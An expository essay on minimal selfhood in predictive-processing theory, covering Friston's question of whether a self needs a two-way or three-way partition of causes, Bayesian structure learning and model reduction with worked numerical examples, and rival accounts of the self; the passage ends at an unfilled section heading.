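# Learning to separate self, other and environment in predictive models, and what minimal selfhood requires

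## Minimal selfhood and the question Friston raised in 2017

Minimal selfhood is the most basic way of being a subject, or of feeling oneself to be one. It comes before reflection, language and any life story, so researchers often look for it in infants. A newborn receives touch, warmth, hunger and sound, but nothing marks which of these sensations come from its own body, which from the person holding it, and which from the room. The review *Neurophysiological dynamics of visceral signals in emotion, self and bodily consciousness* (2025) discusses accounts in which infants can register changes in their bodies and signal them to a carer before they attach any meaning to what they feel. On this view, a hungry baby can cry without any idea that the hunger is its own.

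The neuroscientist Karl Friston argued in 2017 that a learner in this position must first separate the causes of sensation that belong to itself from those that do not. He then asked whether this division into self and non-self is enough for a minimal self. The alternative is that a minimal self also requires dividing non-self into other agents and everything else. A creature that never met another could in principle have a minimal self if the first division is enough, but otherwise even a minimal self requires some grasp of others.

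### Generative models, hidden causes and active inference

Friston's question comes out of a family of theories that treat perception as a kind of inference. The senses are ambiguous. Safron (2021), in *The Radically Embodied Conscious Cybernetic Bayesian Brain*, gives the stock example of an object that could be small and close or large and distant. The object's actual size and distance are hidden causes, which a system cannot observe directly and has to infer from its sensations. A generative model is a probabilistic model of how hidden causes produce those sensations.

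Such a model has two parts, which Friston (2018), in *Am I Self-Conscious?*, lists in a glossary. The prior gives the probability of each hidden cause before any sensation arrives. The likelihood gives the probability of a sensation if a certain cause is at work. Bayes' theorem combines them. With *s* for the hidden cause and *o* for the sensation,

p(*s* | *o*) = p(*o* | *s*) × p(*s*) / p(*o*).

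Take a baby who feels hot, with numbers made up for the purpose. The model gives a 30% chance that the room is overheated and a 70% chance that it is not. In an overheated room the baby feels hot 80% of the time, and in a normal room 10% of the time. The two routes to feeling hot then have probabilities of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, which add up to 0.31. Once the baby does feel hot, the probability of an overheated room rises from 30% to 0.24/0.31, or about 77%. (The total, 0.31, is the model evidence, the probability that the model as a whole gives to the data.)

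Suppose the baby has a fever. Nothing in this model stands for the state of the baby's body, so the baby can only attribute the heat to the room. Careful updating can't fix this, because the model needs another hidden cause. Friston's claim about the newborn is about structure learning, which means finding out which hidden causes a model should contain and how they connect. This is different from learning the values of causes already in the model.

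In this literature, a "belief" is a probability distribution, and "inference" is any process that brings that distribution into line with the data. The proposal is that brain activity approximates such a process. People, including babies, need not calculate deliberately or be aware of the process.

Active inference extends the idea from perception to behaviour. It is the theory that perception, learning and action all serve to increase the evidence for a generative model, in practice by lowering a computable stand-in called free energy. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris (2017), in *Mentalizing homeostasis*, give the example of a person who expects certain weather to have a certain effect on body temperature. If the temperature turns out otherwise, the person can reduce the mismatch between prediction and sensation by revising the expectation about the weather, which is perception, or by walking until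 the body reaches the expected temperature, which is action.

"Prediction" here covers goals as well as forecasts. Safron describes a writer who imagines drinking tea and finds the cup empty. The imagined tea acts as a prediction that doesn't match what the writer senses, and the writer removes the mismatch by going to the kitchen. Treating goals as predictions lets the same mathematics describe both learning about the world and getting what one needs. People also act to gather information, as when they turn on the light in a dark room. Most of a newborn's movements are probably informative in this way, because a movement changes some sensations and not others.

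### Three kinds of sensation

Researchers sort the sensations that a model must explain into three kinds. Exteroception is sensing the world outside the body, through sight, hearing and ordinary touch. Proprioception is sensing the body's position and movement, and people usually group it with the sense of balance. Interoception is sensing the body's condition from within, such as hunger, thirst, warmth, pain, breathing and heartbeat.

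These channels don't supply the missing labels, because a learner can't treat everything that arrives by interoception as "me" and everything that arrives by exteroception as "not me". A baby sees its own hand through exteroception, for example. *Scaffolded acquisition of a robot self–world distinction in a layered architecture model* (2026) quotes the developmental psychologist Philippe Rochat on how the baby could recognize the hand as its own: it sees the hand move and feels it move at the same time and by a matching amount. A learner has to discover this relation between the two channels.

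Interoception is no more reliable a guide, because the route a signal takes may reveal little about its cause. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris follow a newer definition that ties interoception to homeostasis, the upkeep of the body's internal conditions, whatever the source of the signal. On this definition, the pleasure of being stroked is interoceptive even though another person does the stroking. Even the heartbeat may be ambiguous early in life. Southgate (2026), in *How does the developing mind construct a self?*, notes that infants develop inside a body with its own heart and, after birth, spend much of their time pressed against one. An infant's first attempts to model its own heartbeat may therefore mix in the mother's, though this is a conjecture.

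### Two uses of "minimal self"

Authors usually introduce the minimal self by contrasting it with the narrative self, the self of autobiography and plans. *A spectrum of self-processing modes* (2026) describes the minimal self as a pre-reflective awareness of oneself as the immediate subject of experience. Pre-reflective awareness does not depend on thinking about oneself. For example, a person absorbed in catching a ball still feels that the reaching arm is their own.

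*Building and Understanding the Minimal Self* (2021) divides the minimal self into two components. The sense of agency is the sense of having produced an outcome by one's own voluntary action, and the sense of ownership is the sense that a body part or mental state belongs to oneself. The two can occur separately. For example, when a doctor lifts a patient's arm, the patient senses that the arm is their own but not that they moved it.

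The definitions so far concern experience. *Minimal self-models and the free energy principle* (Limanowski and Blankenburg, 2013) makes this explicit with the term "minimal phenomenal selfhood", the basic experience of being a self. Other authors use "minimal self" to mean a capacity. *Building a robotic self* (Butz, Hafner and Lanillos, 2026) sets experience aside and describes a functional minimal self for robots, which engineers can build and test. It is meant to answer two questions, "is this my body?" and "did I do it?", and its basic principle is the ability to tell self-generated signals from external ones.

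Researchers disagree about whether some robots have a minimal self. *Aidification of the self* (2026) considers a humanoid robot called Alter3, whose reactions suggest something like a human illusion of body ownership, and argues that this does not give it a minimal self. The paper holds that the core of the minimal self is a "mineness" that accompanies every experience, and that owning a body covers only part of it. Philosophers also disagree about whether human experience has this mineness. Sá Pereira (2026), in *For-me-ness*, accepts that people experience the world from a point of view and call their experiences their own, but finds no good evidence for a further built-in feeling of mineness. Roboticists and their critics may therefore agree about everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it has a minimal self, largely because they use the term differently.

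### The 2017 exchange

Friston raised his question in *Neuropsychoanalysis*, which early in 2017 published *Mentalizing homeostasis* as a target article, printed with replies from other researchers. In it, Fotopoulou and Tsakiris proposed that bodily care from other people helps to constitute even the most minimal feelings of being an embodied subject. They were entering an old dispute. Sigmund Freud had traced the self to bodily drives that at first have no object, whereas later analysts such as Melanie Klein and Ronald Fairbairn held that infants seek relationships from the start. Developmental psychologists disagreed about whether young infants distinguish themselves from others. Jean Piaget and Donald Winnicott thought that they do not yet do so, while Andrew Meltzoff and Daniel Stern thought that they do.

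In reply, Atzil and Barrett (2017) supported the proposal in *Social regulation of allostasis*. Zahavi and Rochat (2017) asked in *Embodied mentalization and selfhood* whether it gave enough weight to development and to how self-awareness and relations with others influence each other.

Friston's five-page commentary *Self-evidencing babies* (2017) treats minimal selfhood as an inference to the best explanation of sensations that only one creature has access to. In the central passage, which Safron later reprinted as an epigraph, Friston says that under his theory a newborn's one task is to resolve uncertainty about the causes of its exteroceptive, proprioceptive and interoceptive sensations. He argues that the best explanation of those sensations must distinguish the creature from its environment, and that drawing this distinction is therefore the first job of structure learning.

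Up to this point in the passage, Friston makes assertions. He then asks whether minimal selfhood rests on learning models that separate self from non-self, or whether it needs models with "a partition of agency into self, other, and everything else". He does not answer the question there, so the passage does not support either the claim that selfhood needs the three-way partition or the claim that it can do without it.

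With a two-way partition, the newborn's model puts the mother's voice and the hum of a fan in the same class, because the baby produced neither. The model might still predict the two sounds differently, but it would have no category for things that act. A three-way partition adds that category. The word "agency" in Friston's phrase matters because the added category holds only other sources of action, so a moving curtain does not belong there just because it is outside the baby.

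The question also differs from the one the target article tried to answer. Caregivers might shape an infant's model of itself through feeding, holding and warming, yet not appear in that model as a separate class. Someone could therefore accept that other people help to form the minimal self and still hold that it contains only a two-way partition.

Friston asks about "a concept or experience of minimal selfhood", and the answer may differ between the two. Southgate reserves "concept" for a representation that an infant can call up when the relevant feeling is absent, and so can use to think about itself. A common but contested sign of such a concept is touching a mark on one's own face after seeing it in a mirror. In Western cultures, about half of children do this by 18 months and almost all by 24 months. Long before then, signals such as feedback from the muscles guide an infant's movements.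 Both sides would be partly right if the concept needed a category of other agents but the experience did not.

In 2018 Friston wrote that self-consciousness requires a generative model that can distinguish self from another. On his account, self-consciousness involves asking who caused a sensation: "did I cause that or did you?" Self-consciousness in this sense demands more than minimal selfhood as most authors define it, so the 2018 claim does not settle the 2017 question.

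### Boundary, model and experience

Discussions of these questions often fail to distinguish having a boundary from representing it or feeling like a self. A drop of oil in water has a boundary. Friston uses it as an example of a thing that persists, because one can measure it again after three minutes, whereas a drop of ink will have dispersed. Theorists describe such boundaries with a statistical construct called a Markov blanket. A thing can have a boundary in this sense without representing it.

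In *Temporal depth in a coherent self and in depersonalization*, Tolchinsky, Levin and colleagues (2025) describe the self as a model, distinct from the organism that builds it, and the boundary of the self as the organism's model of its biological boundary. On this view, a person's physical body is not part of the self, although the person's model of that body usually is. A system can model its surroundings without modelling its own boundary. A thermostat, for example, tracks the temperature of a room, but nothing in it represents the difference between the thermostat and the room.

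The rubber hand illusion shows that a person's model of their body's boundary can change while the boundary itself, the skin, stays the same. An experimenter strokes a visible rubber hand and the participant's own hidden hand at the same time, and the participant comes to feel the rubber hand as part of their body. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris explain the effect as a change in the model, in which the brain gives less weight to signals about the real arm's position and adopts the more plausible hypothesis that the visible hand is its own.

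In that experiment, the experience changes along with the model. Limanowski and Friston argue in *Attenuating oneself* that the two normally go together but can diverge. They interpret reports of "selfless" experiences as rare cases in which a conscious system's computational self-modelling and its felt selfhood no longer match. Other interpretations are possible, but theirs means that even within Friston's own framework, one cannot simply infer the experience from the model.

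In his argument about the newborn, Friston starts from a creature that already has a boundary and argues that the best model of its sensations will represent the difference between creature and environment. To conclude that the creature also experiences a self, we need another premise that connects representing a self with experiencing one. A robot that correctly works out that it moved its own arm has answered "did I do it?" in the sense that Butz and colleagues intend, but without that premise, whether it feels like anything to be that robot remains open.

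## How a learner chooses the structure of its model

The baby in the earlier example has to change its model to recognise its fever. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) gives a general account of how a learner could do that. The account is intended as a plan for artificial agents that learn about the world and about what others want, but most of it applies to any learner that has to explain its sensations.

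### States, parameters and structure

Da Costa and colleagues divide what a learner doesn't know into states, parameters and structure. States are current conditions, such as whether the room is overheated tonight. Parameters are longer-lasting quantities that link causes to sensations, such as the 80% chance that an overheated room makes the baby feel hot. Structure covers whether the model includes fevers, and whether a fever affects warmth, appetite or both.

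A baby can learn much about the state of the room from one sensation, but it needs many nights to estimate how often overheated rooms make it hot, and probably more to learn that fevers exist. Programmers therefore usually have a simulated agent infer states after every observation, parameters after a small batch of observations, and structure after a larger batch. The brain may separate these timescales too. Da Costa and colleagues think it plausible that the firing rates of neurons encode states and that the strengths of their connections encode parameters, but they only ask whether slower changes in the coupling between groups of neurons encode structure.

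### Accuracy, complexity and free energy

To choose between structures, a learner needs a score. In this theory the score is model evidence, usually in the form of its logarithm, which splits into two terms:

log p(*o*) = accuracy − complexity

Accuracy is the average of log p(*o* | *s*), the log probability of the sensations given their causes, weighted by what the learner believes after the sensations arrive. Complexity is how far the learner's beliefs after the sensations are from its beliefs before them, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For beliefs *q* and *p*, this divergence is the sum of *q* × log(*q*/*p*) over all the possibilities. It is zero if the two beliefs are identical and positive otherwise.

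The baby who feels hot can serve as an example again. Its belief that the room is overheated rose from 0.3 to 0.774, so its belief that the room is normal fell from 0.7 to 0.226. With natural logarithms:

- accuracy = 0.774 × log 0.8 + 0.226 × log 0.1 ≈ −0.69
- complexity = 0.774 × log(0.774/0.3) + 0.226 × log(0.226/0.7) ≈ 0.48

The difference is −1.17, which is the logarithm of 0.31, the model evidence in the original example.

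Complexity in this sense is how far the learner had to move from its starting beliefs to account for the data, not the number of parts in its model. A model with many adjustable parts can usually fit past data well, including accidents that won't recur, but the learner has to change its beliefs a lot to achieve that fit.

Computing the evidence exactly means averaging over every possible combination of unknowns, which is rarely feasible in a large model. The learner can instead take an approximate belief *q*(*s*) and compute its free energy:

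*F* = complexity of *q* − accuracy of *q* = −log p(*o*) + (divergence of *q* from the exact posterior)

The divergence can't be negative, so free energy is never lower than the negative log evidence. If the baby ignored the heat and left its belief at 30%, the complexity would be zero but the accuracy would be −1.68, giving a free energy of 1.68. Updating to 77% lowers it to 1.17, the lowest value any belief can give. The gap between free energy and the negative log evidence can differ between models, so the model with the lowest free energy won't always have the most evidence. Some papers, including *Bayesian model reduction* (Friston, Parr and Zeidman, 2018), reverse the sign of free energy and maximise it instead.

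### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor is the ratio of two models' evidence for the same data. If the learner considered the models equally likely beforehand, the Bayes factor gives the odds between them afterwards.

Suppose the baby can also feel whether the air on its face is cool, which happens 5% of the time in an overheated room and 90% of the time in a normal one. A rival model adds a fever, which is present on 10% of nights and makes the baby feel hot 90% of the time whatever the room is like. On a night when the baby feels hot in cool air, the two models have the following evidence:

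- room only: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.075
- room and fever: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.645 + 0.9 × 0.075 ≈ 0.126

The 0.645 is the overall chance of cool air. The Bayes factor is about 1.7 in favour of the fever, which is weak evidence. Five such nights, if independent, give a combined Bayes factor of about 13.

On an ordinary night, when the air is cool and the baby doesn't feel hot, the evidence is 0.570 for the room-only model and 0.519 for the model that includes a fever. After ten ordinary nights, the odds are about 2.5 to 1 against including the fever. An unneeded cause lowers a model's evidence because some of the probability goes to fevers that never come, which leaves less for what actually happens.

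### Adding a cause

The fever example compares two models already written down, but a learner also needs a way to arrive at the richer one. In *An Active Inference Approach to Modeling Structure Learning*, Smith, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2020) gave a simulated agent spare "slots", hidden causes that at first predict every sensation about equally. When the agent observes something, it infers which cause best explains the observation. If a spare slot does better than any cause the agent already knows, the agent assigns the observation to that slot. It then counts which features occur with the slot, so the slot's predictions gradually become specific.

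The agent's world contained four kinds of bird and four kinds of fish, each with a unique combination of size (big or small), colour (gray or colourful) and wings or gills. A blank slot gives any combination a probability of about one in eight. An agent that knows hawks but not sturgeon gives a hawk almost no chance of having gills, so it assigns a sturgeon to the blank slot. During learning, the agent saw 2,000 animals without labels or feedback on its classifications. Smith and colleagues tested it by having it name the animals.

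When only the sturgeon was missing, the agent reached 100% accuracy after about 50 exposures. With two animals missing, accuracy averaged 98.75% after all 2,000 exposures. With all four birds missing, six of eight runs ended between 92.5% and 98.8%, but in the other two the agent failed to learn one of the birds and scored 72.5%. One kind of error was to mistake most parrots for hawks, because the agent had learned only that there are large birds. An agent that began with no concepts averaged 81%, whereas one that could already tell birds from fish scored 93% to 98% in seven of eight runs. Learning broad categories first apparently made the narrower ones easier to learn.

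The agent also had to leave a slot empty when it didn't need it. Smith and colleagues showed it 80 examples of seven animals it already knew, and the eighth slot stayed unused. When they then introduced hawks, the agent used the slot to learn the new animal. Its model expanded only in a limited sense, because the programmers had fixed the maximum number of causes and the relevant features in advance.

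### Removing causes without refitting

A learner that adds causes freely will end up with some it doesn't need. Bayesian model reduction lets it compare the evidence for smaller models using the large model alone, without fitting each smaller one to all its past data. This saves a lot of computation because there may be thousands of smaller models to try.

The method treats a smaller model as the large one with a stricter prior. A prior that fixes the strength of a connection at zero, for example, removes the connection. Both models then have the same likelihood, p(*o* | *θ*), where *θ* stands for the parameters. If one writes out Bayes' theorem for each model and divides one equation by the other, the likelihood cancels. With p for the full model and p′ for the reduced one, what remains is

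p′(*o*) / p(*o*) = average of p′(*θ*) / p(*θ*),

where the average is over the full model's beliefs after seeing the data. The left-hand side is the Bayes factor, and nothing on the right requires going back to the data.

Suppose a baby's model allows the movement of a toy above the cot to affect how warm the baby feels. The prior gives 20% to each of five possible strengths for this connection, including zero. After some weeks, the belief that the strength is zero has risen to 60%. The reduced prior gives zero a probability of 100%, five times the original 20%, and rules out the other strengths. The average ratio is 0.6 × 5 = 3, so the model without the connection has three times the evidence of the model with it, and the learner should drop the connection. If the belief in zero had instead fallen to 2%, the ratio would be 0.1 and the learner should keep the connection.

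The method can only remove parts of a model. Friston and colleagues acknowledge in the 2018 paper that the full model must contain all the parameters of any model under consideration. A baby whose model has no place for fevers therefore can't discover them by reduction. Da Costa and colleagues add that a learner should reduce its model only after gathering enough data, since otherwise it may fit the prior to chance patterns in the data. When those conditions are met, the method saves a lot of computation. *Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* (2026) describes an agent that learned by interacting with a physical system and then removed its redundant hidden states this way, without retraining for each candidate model.

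Smith and colleagues also tested whether reduction could recover the right number of causes. They gave an agent eight slots, showed it between two and seven kinds of animal, 250 times each, and then compared reduced models. They ran each condition 100 times.

| Kinds of animal shown | Runs that kept the right number | Most common wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 56 | 6 kinds (31 runs) |
| 6 | 69 | 7 kinds (18 runs) |
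| 5 | 80 | 6 kinds (16 runs) |
| 4 | 45 | 5 kinds (30 runs) |
| 3 | 0 | 2 kinds (89 runs) |
| 2 | 0 | 5 kinds (57 runs) |

In the bottom row, the agent had learned two or three copies of "bird" and two or three of "fish", and reduction failed to merge them. The copies did little harm, because the agent would still have reported only birds and fish. When Smith and colleagues supplied the correct features of each animal in advance, reduction found the right number in every run, so the errors probably came from imperfect learning before reduction. The result still matters for claims about the self, because a learner of this sort won't necessarily form a model with two categories even if its sensations have two kinds of cause.

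### Growing and pruning a model of an arcade game

Smith and colleagues' agent began with its slots in place, whereas Friston, Parr and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, started with an almost empty model and let it grow. Their agent had to learn a small arcade game on a 12-by-9-pixel screen. The player moves a paddle to return a ball towards rows of targets, and only the central targets earn a reward. The player loses by missing the ball or letting a bomb land on the paddle. The game has 69,984 possible states and 258,552 transitions between them.

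Learning went through three phases:

1. The agent watched 10,000 frames of random play and worked out which parts of its input varied together. This gave the model its general layout, with two levels, but no content.
2. It watched short games of random play that included at least one reward, and added a hidden state for each new pattern. After each game it discarded states that led to a loss, and states with no path to or from a reward within 32 steps. After about 170 games the model had more than 2,000 states, and removing dead ends cut these to 986.
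3. The agent played for itself, choosing the shortest route to the next reward and continuing to add states where it met something new. The number of states levelled off at 1,037.

The agent played perfectly from the start of the third phase, earning the maximum of 11 rewards with no losses in each of 50 games. Merging states that had the same consequences for the score and the paddle then reduced the model to about 700 states, and the agent still avoided losses. But when Friston and colleagues stopped the second phase early, so that the model grew less, the agent began to miss the ball after about 200 frames.

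The game shows that a model can acquire most of its structure from experience. But the agent kept states because they lay on a route to a reward, not only because it had evidence for them, so it could discard a real feature of the game that didn't help it score. Friston and colleagues note that the method assumes some observations are rewards and others costs, and that it looks for cycles of play that can continue indefinitely, so they think it would be very unlikely to learn chess, which ends at checkmate.

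The agent received the paddle's position through a channel separate from the pixels, so it didn't have to find out which object on the screen it controlled. Friston attributes a similar problem to the newborn.

### Too many structures, and ties between them

Both simulations tightly restricted the structures that the agent could consider. Without restrictions, the number of possible structures soon becomes unmanageable as variables are added. Researchers usually draw a causal structure as a directed acyclic network, in which arrows run from causes to effects and no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. There is one such network for one variable and there are three for two variables (no arrow, or an arrow in either direction). For three, four and five labelled variables there are 25, 543 and 29,281. A newborn's problem is harder than these figures suggest, because it doesn't know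 how many variables there are.

A learner can't score every network, so search methods usually sample them. One family starts from a candidate structure and repeatedly makes small random changes, such as adding or removing a cause, favouring more probable structures. Da Costa and colleagues speculate that the brain considers only a few causal hypotheses at once, because people can hold only a few objects in short-term memory.

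Even an exhaustive search might not find a single winner. Suppose that a baby's kicks, the movement of a toy and the ringing of a bell tend to occur together, but that kicks and rings are unrelated once one knows whether the toy moved. Three structures imply this pattern:

- kick → toy → bell
- bell → toy → kick
- kick ← toy → bell

Structures that imply the same pattern of independence between variables are Markov-equivalent, and no amount of observational data can distinguish them without further assumptions. A structure in which kick and bell both move the toy implies a different pattern, so observational data can rule it out. Acting can help distinguish Markov-equivalent structures. For example, if the baby kicks at moments of its own choosing and the toy moves, that supports an arrow from kick to toy.

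How common such ties are depends on the kind of network. *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models* (Gillispie, 2013) counts networks of up to ten variables and finds that the ratio of distinguishable classes to networks settles at about 0.267, or slightly under four networks per class on average. *On the number and size of Markov equivalence classes* (2022) proves that the expected size of a typical acyclic network's class stays bounded as variables are added. But in the worst case, where an arrow joins every pair of variables, a network of *n* variables belongs to a class of *n*! networks.

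These results assume that the learner observes all the common causes and that there are no feedback loops. *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (2025) drops each assumption in turn, and in both cases the expected size of a class grows at least exponentially with the number of variables. Neither assumption holds for an infant, because much of what affects it is hidden and it influences a carer who influences it in return. Da Costa and colleagues recommend that a learner spread its belief over several structures, since committing to one risks overfitting. If several structures are equally good, finding a division between self and non-self in one of them isn't enough to show that the best model must contain it.

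### How innate knowledge narrows the search

A learner that starts with some knowledge of the world can ignore most structures from the outset. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025), for example, a simulated agent faces three coloured balls, can look at only one at a time, and has to name a colour. The centre ball determines which ball's colour is correct: the left ball's if the centre is red, its own if green, and the right ball's if blue. The agent knows everything about the game except this rule.

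There are 432 combinations of ball colours, gaze and choice. If each could independently be right or wrong, there would be 2^432 possible rules. Instead, the agent assumes that the colour of one ball indicates which ball to match. Any of the three balls could be the indicator, and its three colours could correspond to the three locations in 27 ways, which leaves 81 rules. The agent can then compare all of them by Bayesian model reduction.

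The agent also chose actions for what they would reveal about the rule. Over 64 games it took an average of 19.4 trials to discover the rule, compared with 28.5 for an agent that explored only to find out the colours of the balls. It committed to a rule once it calculated that the odds in favour had passed about nine million to one, yet in one game it settled on a wrong rule after six trials. Friston and colleagues had also made sure that the true rule was among the 81. This matters because a learner whose starting assumptions exclude the truth will only reach a wrong answer sooner by narrowing its search.

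Evolution may have given animals assumptions that are usually safe. Da Costa and colleagues use the term "core knowledge" for prior knowledge that would hold in any world the learner could be born into. Drawing on developmental psychology, they credit human infants with at least seven systems of core knowledge, covering objects, places, agents, numbers, geometry, social groups and other people's mental states. One example is that agents, unlike objects, can interact at a distance. Such knowledge improves the evidence for an infant's model. It lowers complexity because the infant starts closer to the beliefs it will end up with, and it reduces accuracy little so long as it is true. They cite work in which adding core knowledge to artificial agents learning simple Atari games made their course of learning more like that of humans.

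This account fits poorly with the idea that separating self from non-self is the first job of structure learning. Da Costa and colleagues, who include Friston, say that core knowledge divides the world into classes such as objects and agents, so the infant needn't learn the division. They don't list the self as a separate class. If they are right, a newborn could have a category for agents before it has worked out which of its sensations it causes itself.

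## The argument that the best model separates self from non-self

Friston states the argument about the newborn in only a few sentences. Written out as premises, it runs:

1. A creature must resolve uncertainty about the causes of its sensations.
2. Some of its sensations have causes that are available only to that creature.
3. A model that separates these causes from all others explains the sensations as a whole better than a model that does not.
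4. Learning by model evidence will therefore select the model that separates them.

A newborn plausibly fits the first premise, since it must learn what brings food and warmth, but some living things don't. In the 2018 essay, Friston says that only creatures that can model the future act to reduce their uncertainty. A virus only responds to present conditions, so the argument doesn't cover it.

The second premise is ambiguous, because "available only to that creature" could describe sensations or causes. Friston's abstract mentions sensations "uniquely available to a self". In one sense, that is true of everything a baby senses. Other people can hear the fan, but nobody else has the baby's experience of hearing it. If this kind of privacy distinguished self from non-self, the hum of the fan would count as part of the baby. The argument therefore has to be about causes. The best candidates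 are the baby's motor commands, because only the baby's brain can use a copy of each command as data.

A fever is also a cause inside the baby, but no command goes with it. A model could therefore define the self as either the effects of the baby's actions or the baby's body. If someone ties a toy to the baby's ankle, the first definition includes the toy's movement but excludes the fever. Woźniak (2024), in *How to grow a self*, argues that the distinction based on action comes first. Interoceptive signals usually change slowly and show a less clear pattern, so the brain probably classes them as its own only after it has learned the distinction through movement.

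### What "best" depends on

*Why should any body have a self?*, by the philosophers Hohwy and Michael, gives an example of how the third premise could be true. Every so often, everything a perceiver sees goes dark for a moment. The light may be flickering, or the perceiver may be blinking.

With made-up numbers, suppose a baby blinks at two moments out of ten, and darkness comes at exactly those two. One model says that the light fails 20% of the time, whatever the baby does. The other says that darkness follows a command to blink 95% of the time, and otherwise comes 1% of the time. Given when the commands occurred, the evidence is:

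- flickering light: 0.2² × 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.0067
- own blinks: 0.95² × 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.83

The Bayes factor is about 124 in favour of the model that separates the baby's own effects. Now suppose that the baby's brain keeps no copy of its commands. The second model can then predict only that darkness comes 19.8% of the time, and its evidence falls to 0.0067 too. The Bayes factor is now almost exactly 1, because the separation helps only if the learner has a record of what it did.

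Where there is such a record, the evidence can build up quickly. Da Costa and colleagues hold that learning structure takes more data than perceiving or learning parameters, but a baby moves all day and its movements have regular effects, so even a newborn may get enough. Safron calls the body a near-ideal first thing to learn about because it is always there to observe, even before birth, affects several senses at once, and responds to action.

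Which model is best also depends on which models the learner can consider. Woźniak points out that a brain can't conclude that "me" caused the darkness unless it already has at least a rudimentary model of such a cause. The baby who blamed a fever on the room was limited in the same way.

To explain where the first such model could come from, Woźniak describes an idealised fetus that treats all its sensations as noise. It moves at random, and some sensations vary with its motor commands much more regularly than those produced by its mother's movements do. Its brain uses something like cluster analysis to sort sensations into those it can predict from its commands and those it can't. These two categories are the first models of self and environment. Woźniak also thinks it highly plausible that evolution has given most animals with nervous systems this distinction because it is so useful. On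 either account, the baby has the distinction at birth and doesn't need to learn it afterwards.

The fourth premise assumes that a learner will find the best model if that model is within its reach. But searches can stop early, as happened in one of the 64 games with coloured balls. Friston and colleagues point out that the reasoning in those games relies on the agent having first learned how its world works and what its actions do. That fits the idea that a learner must identify its own effects early on. It also means the simulation assumed this knowledge, so it can't show how a learner gets it.

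Safron suggests that a set of predictions may become dominant either because it matches the world or because it arose early and shaped everything the learner modelled afterwards, whether or not it was accurate. Safron thinks models of the embodied self are good candidates for this dominant set, mainly because they explain so many sensations together. But if arising early is enough for dominance, then people keeping a division between self and non-self all their lives is weak evidence that the best model includes that division.

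### Doing without the division

A thermostat that controls a heater changes the temperature it measures, yet it can keep a room at 20 degrees without separating its own effect from the sun's. Whatever caused the temperature, the right response is to turn on the heater when the room is below 20 degrees. Separating causes helps only when the right response depends on the cause. For example, a fish that senses a sudden current should flee if a predator made it, but not if its own tail did.

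Many animals, even relatively simple ones, have circuits that deal with this problem, as *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) describes. When the animal moves, its nervous system sends its sensory systems a copy of the motor command or a prediction of the sensations the movement should cause. The sensory systems then weaken or cancel the expected input, so what remains is more likely to come from outside. The paper treats such circuits as a way of establishing a boundary between self and world. But the cancelling requires only a prediction of what each movement will do, not a hidden cause that represents the animal.

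*From Prediction to Self* (2026) reports a similar case in a small artificial network. The network predicts four channels of input and produces an action that alters the first. It makes all its predictions through a single output, and nothing in its design separates self from world. The researchers also trained a control version in which random noise with matching statistics replaced the network's action. They then removed the action for 2,000 steps. The network that had influenced its input recovered to 74.8% of its original accuracy, and the control to 57.2%.

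The paper concludes that the first network had implicitly learned which changes it caused. The recovery figures alone are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it. The paper relies more on another test, in which only the encoding learned through real influence persisted once the training signal was gone.

Friston could count the fish and the network as examples of the division if "separates" only means that a system handles the two kinds of input differently. His theory allows an organism to *be* a model of its environment instead of having one, an idea that *Dynamical Relations in the Self-Pattern* takes up. On that reading, a fish with a cancelling circuit is a model that separates self from non-self. This makes the argument easier to defend but weakens its conclusion, which no longer implies that anything in the fish represents the fish.

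It is also unclear whether a best explanation can support the claim that a model "must" separate self from non-self. In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, Friston describes Bayesian inference as abductive, meaning that it looks for the best explanation of the data, and says that there is "no truth pointing". Because model evidence penalises complexity, a model that leaves out a real distinction can beat one that includes it. For an animal whose movements hardly changed what it sensed, separating self from non-self would make the model more complex but almost no more accurate.

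So the argument supports the conclusion that the best model will separate self from non-self if the creature's actions affect its sensations in regular ways, it has access to its own commands, and it can consider a model that includes the division. These conditions probably hold for human newborns, so Friston's claim is a reasonable empirical hypothesis about them, but it doesn't follow from the nature of inference alone.

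### The self as a set of deeply hidden causes

Hohwy and Michael derive a self without treating it as a special case. On their account, the brain works to minimise its long-run average prediction error, the mismatch between what its model predicts and what it senses. The model includes the body because the body affects the senses, just as rain or a chair does. For example, a chair might creak because the person sitting in it has gained weight.

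The best model includes indirect causes of the body's behaviour because they help predict it. People blink more when startled, but also when a puff of air hits the eye, so a model that includes fear can distinguish the two cases. Similarly, someone who keeps leaving parties early might be becoming more introverted or depressed, or the parties might have got worse.

Hohwy and Michael compare these further causes to the seasons, which people know through rain, snow and falling leaves. They identify the self with the whole network of such causes inside the organism, including its desires, fears, standing beliefs and character traits. The network covers timescales from the second or two it takes to reach for a cup to the decades a trait may last. This is their reply to David Hume, who looked inward and reported only particular perceptions, such as heat or pain, and never a self. They think Hume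 made the same mistake as someone who complains of seeing snow and blossom but never a season.

The self here is the set of causes, not just a story about them, so people can be wrong about themselves. But a person's model of these causes is also one of them. For example, someone who has learned that they seek out classical music may move to Vienna to hear more of it. This makes the theory circular and raises the question of what keeps such a model accurate.

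Hohwy and Michael answer that children first use models of agents, with goals and beliefs, to understand adults, and then grow to resemble those models. They also cite a patient whose brain hemispheres surgeons had disconnected. Experimenters showed her right hemisphere an instruction to leave the room. When they asked her left hemisphere what she was doing, she said she was going to get a soda, and then she got one. In this theory, other people help to make a self-model accurate and stable, but they are not part of the argument for having one.

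This self contains far more than a minimal self. The theory also lacks Friston's third premise. A model could include blinking, fear and hunger because each improves its predictions, and still have no class containing everything inside the organism and nothing else. Hohwy and Michael reply that the levels of the model depend on one another, and that the top level contains a belief that one exists as an agent. They derive this belief from Friston's free energy theory and call the link speculative. Without that link, their argument shows only that a creature's model includes many causes that happen to be its own, not that the model separates self from non-self.

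### Does a beetle represent itself?

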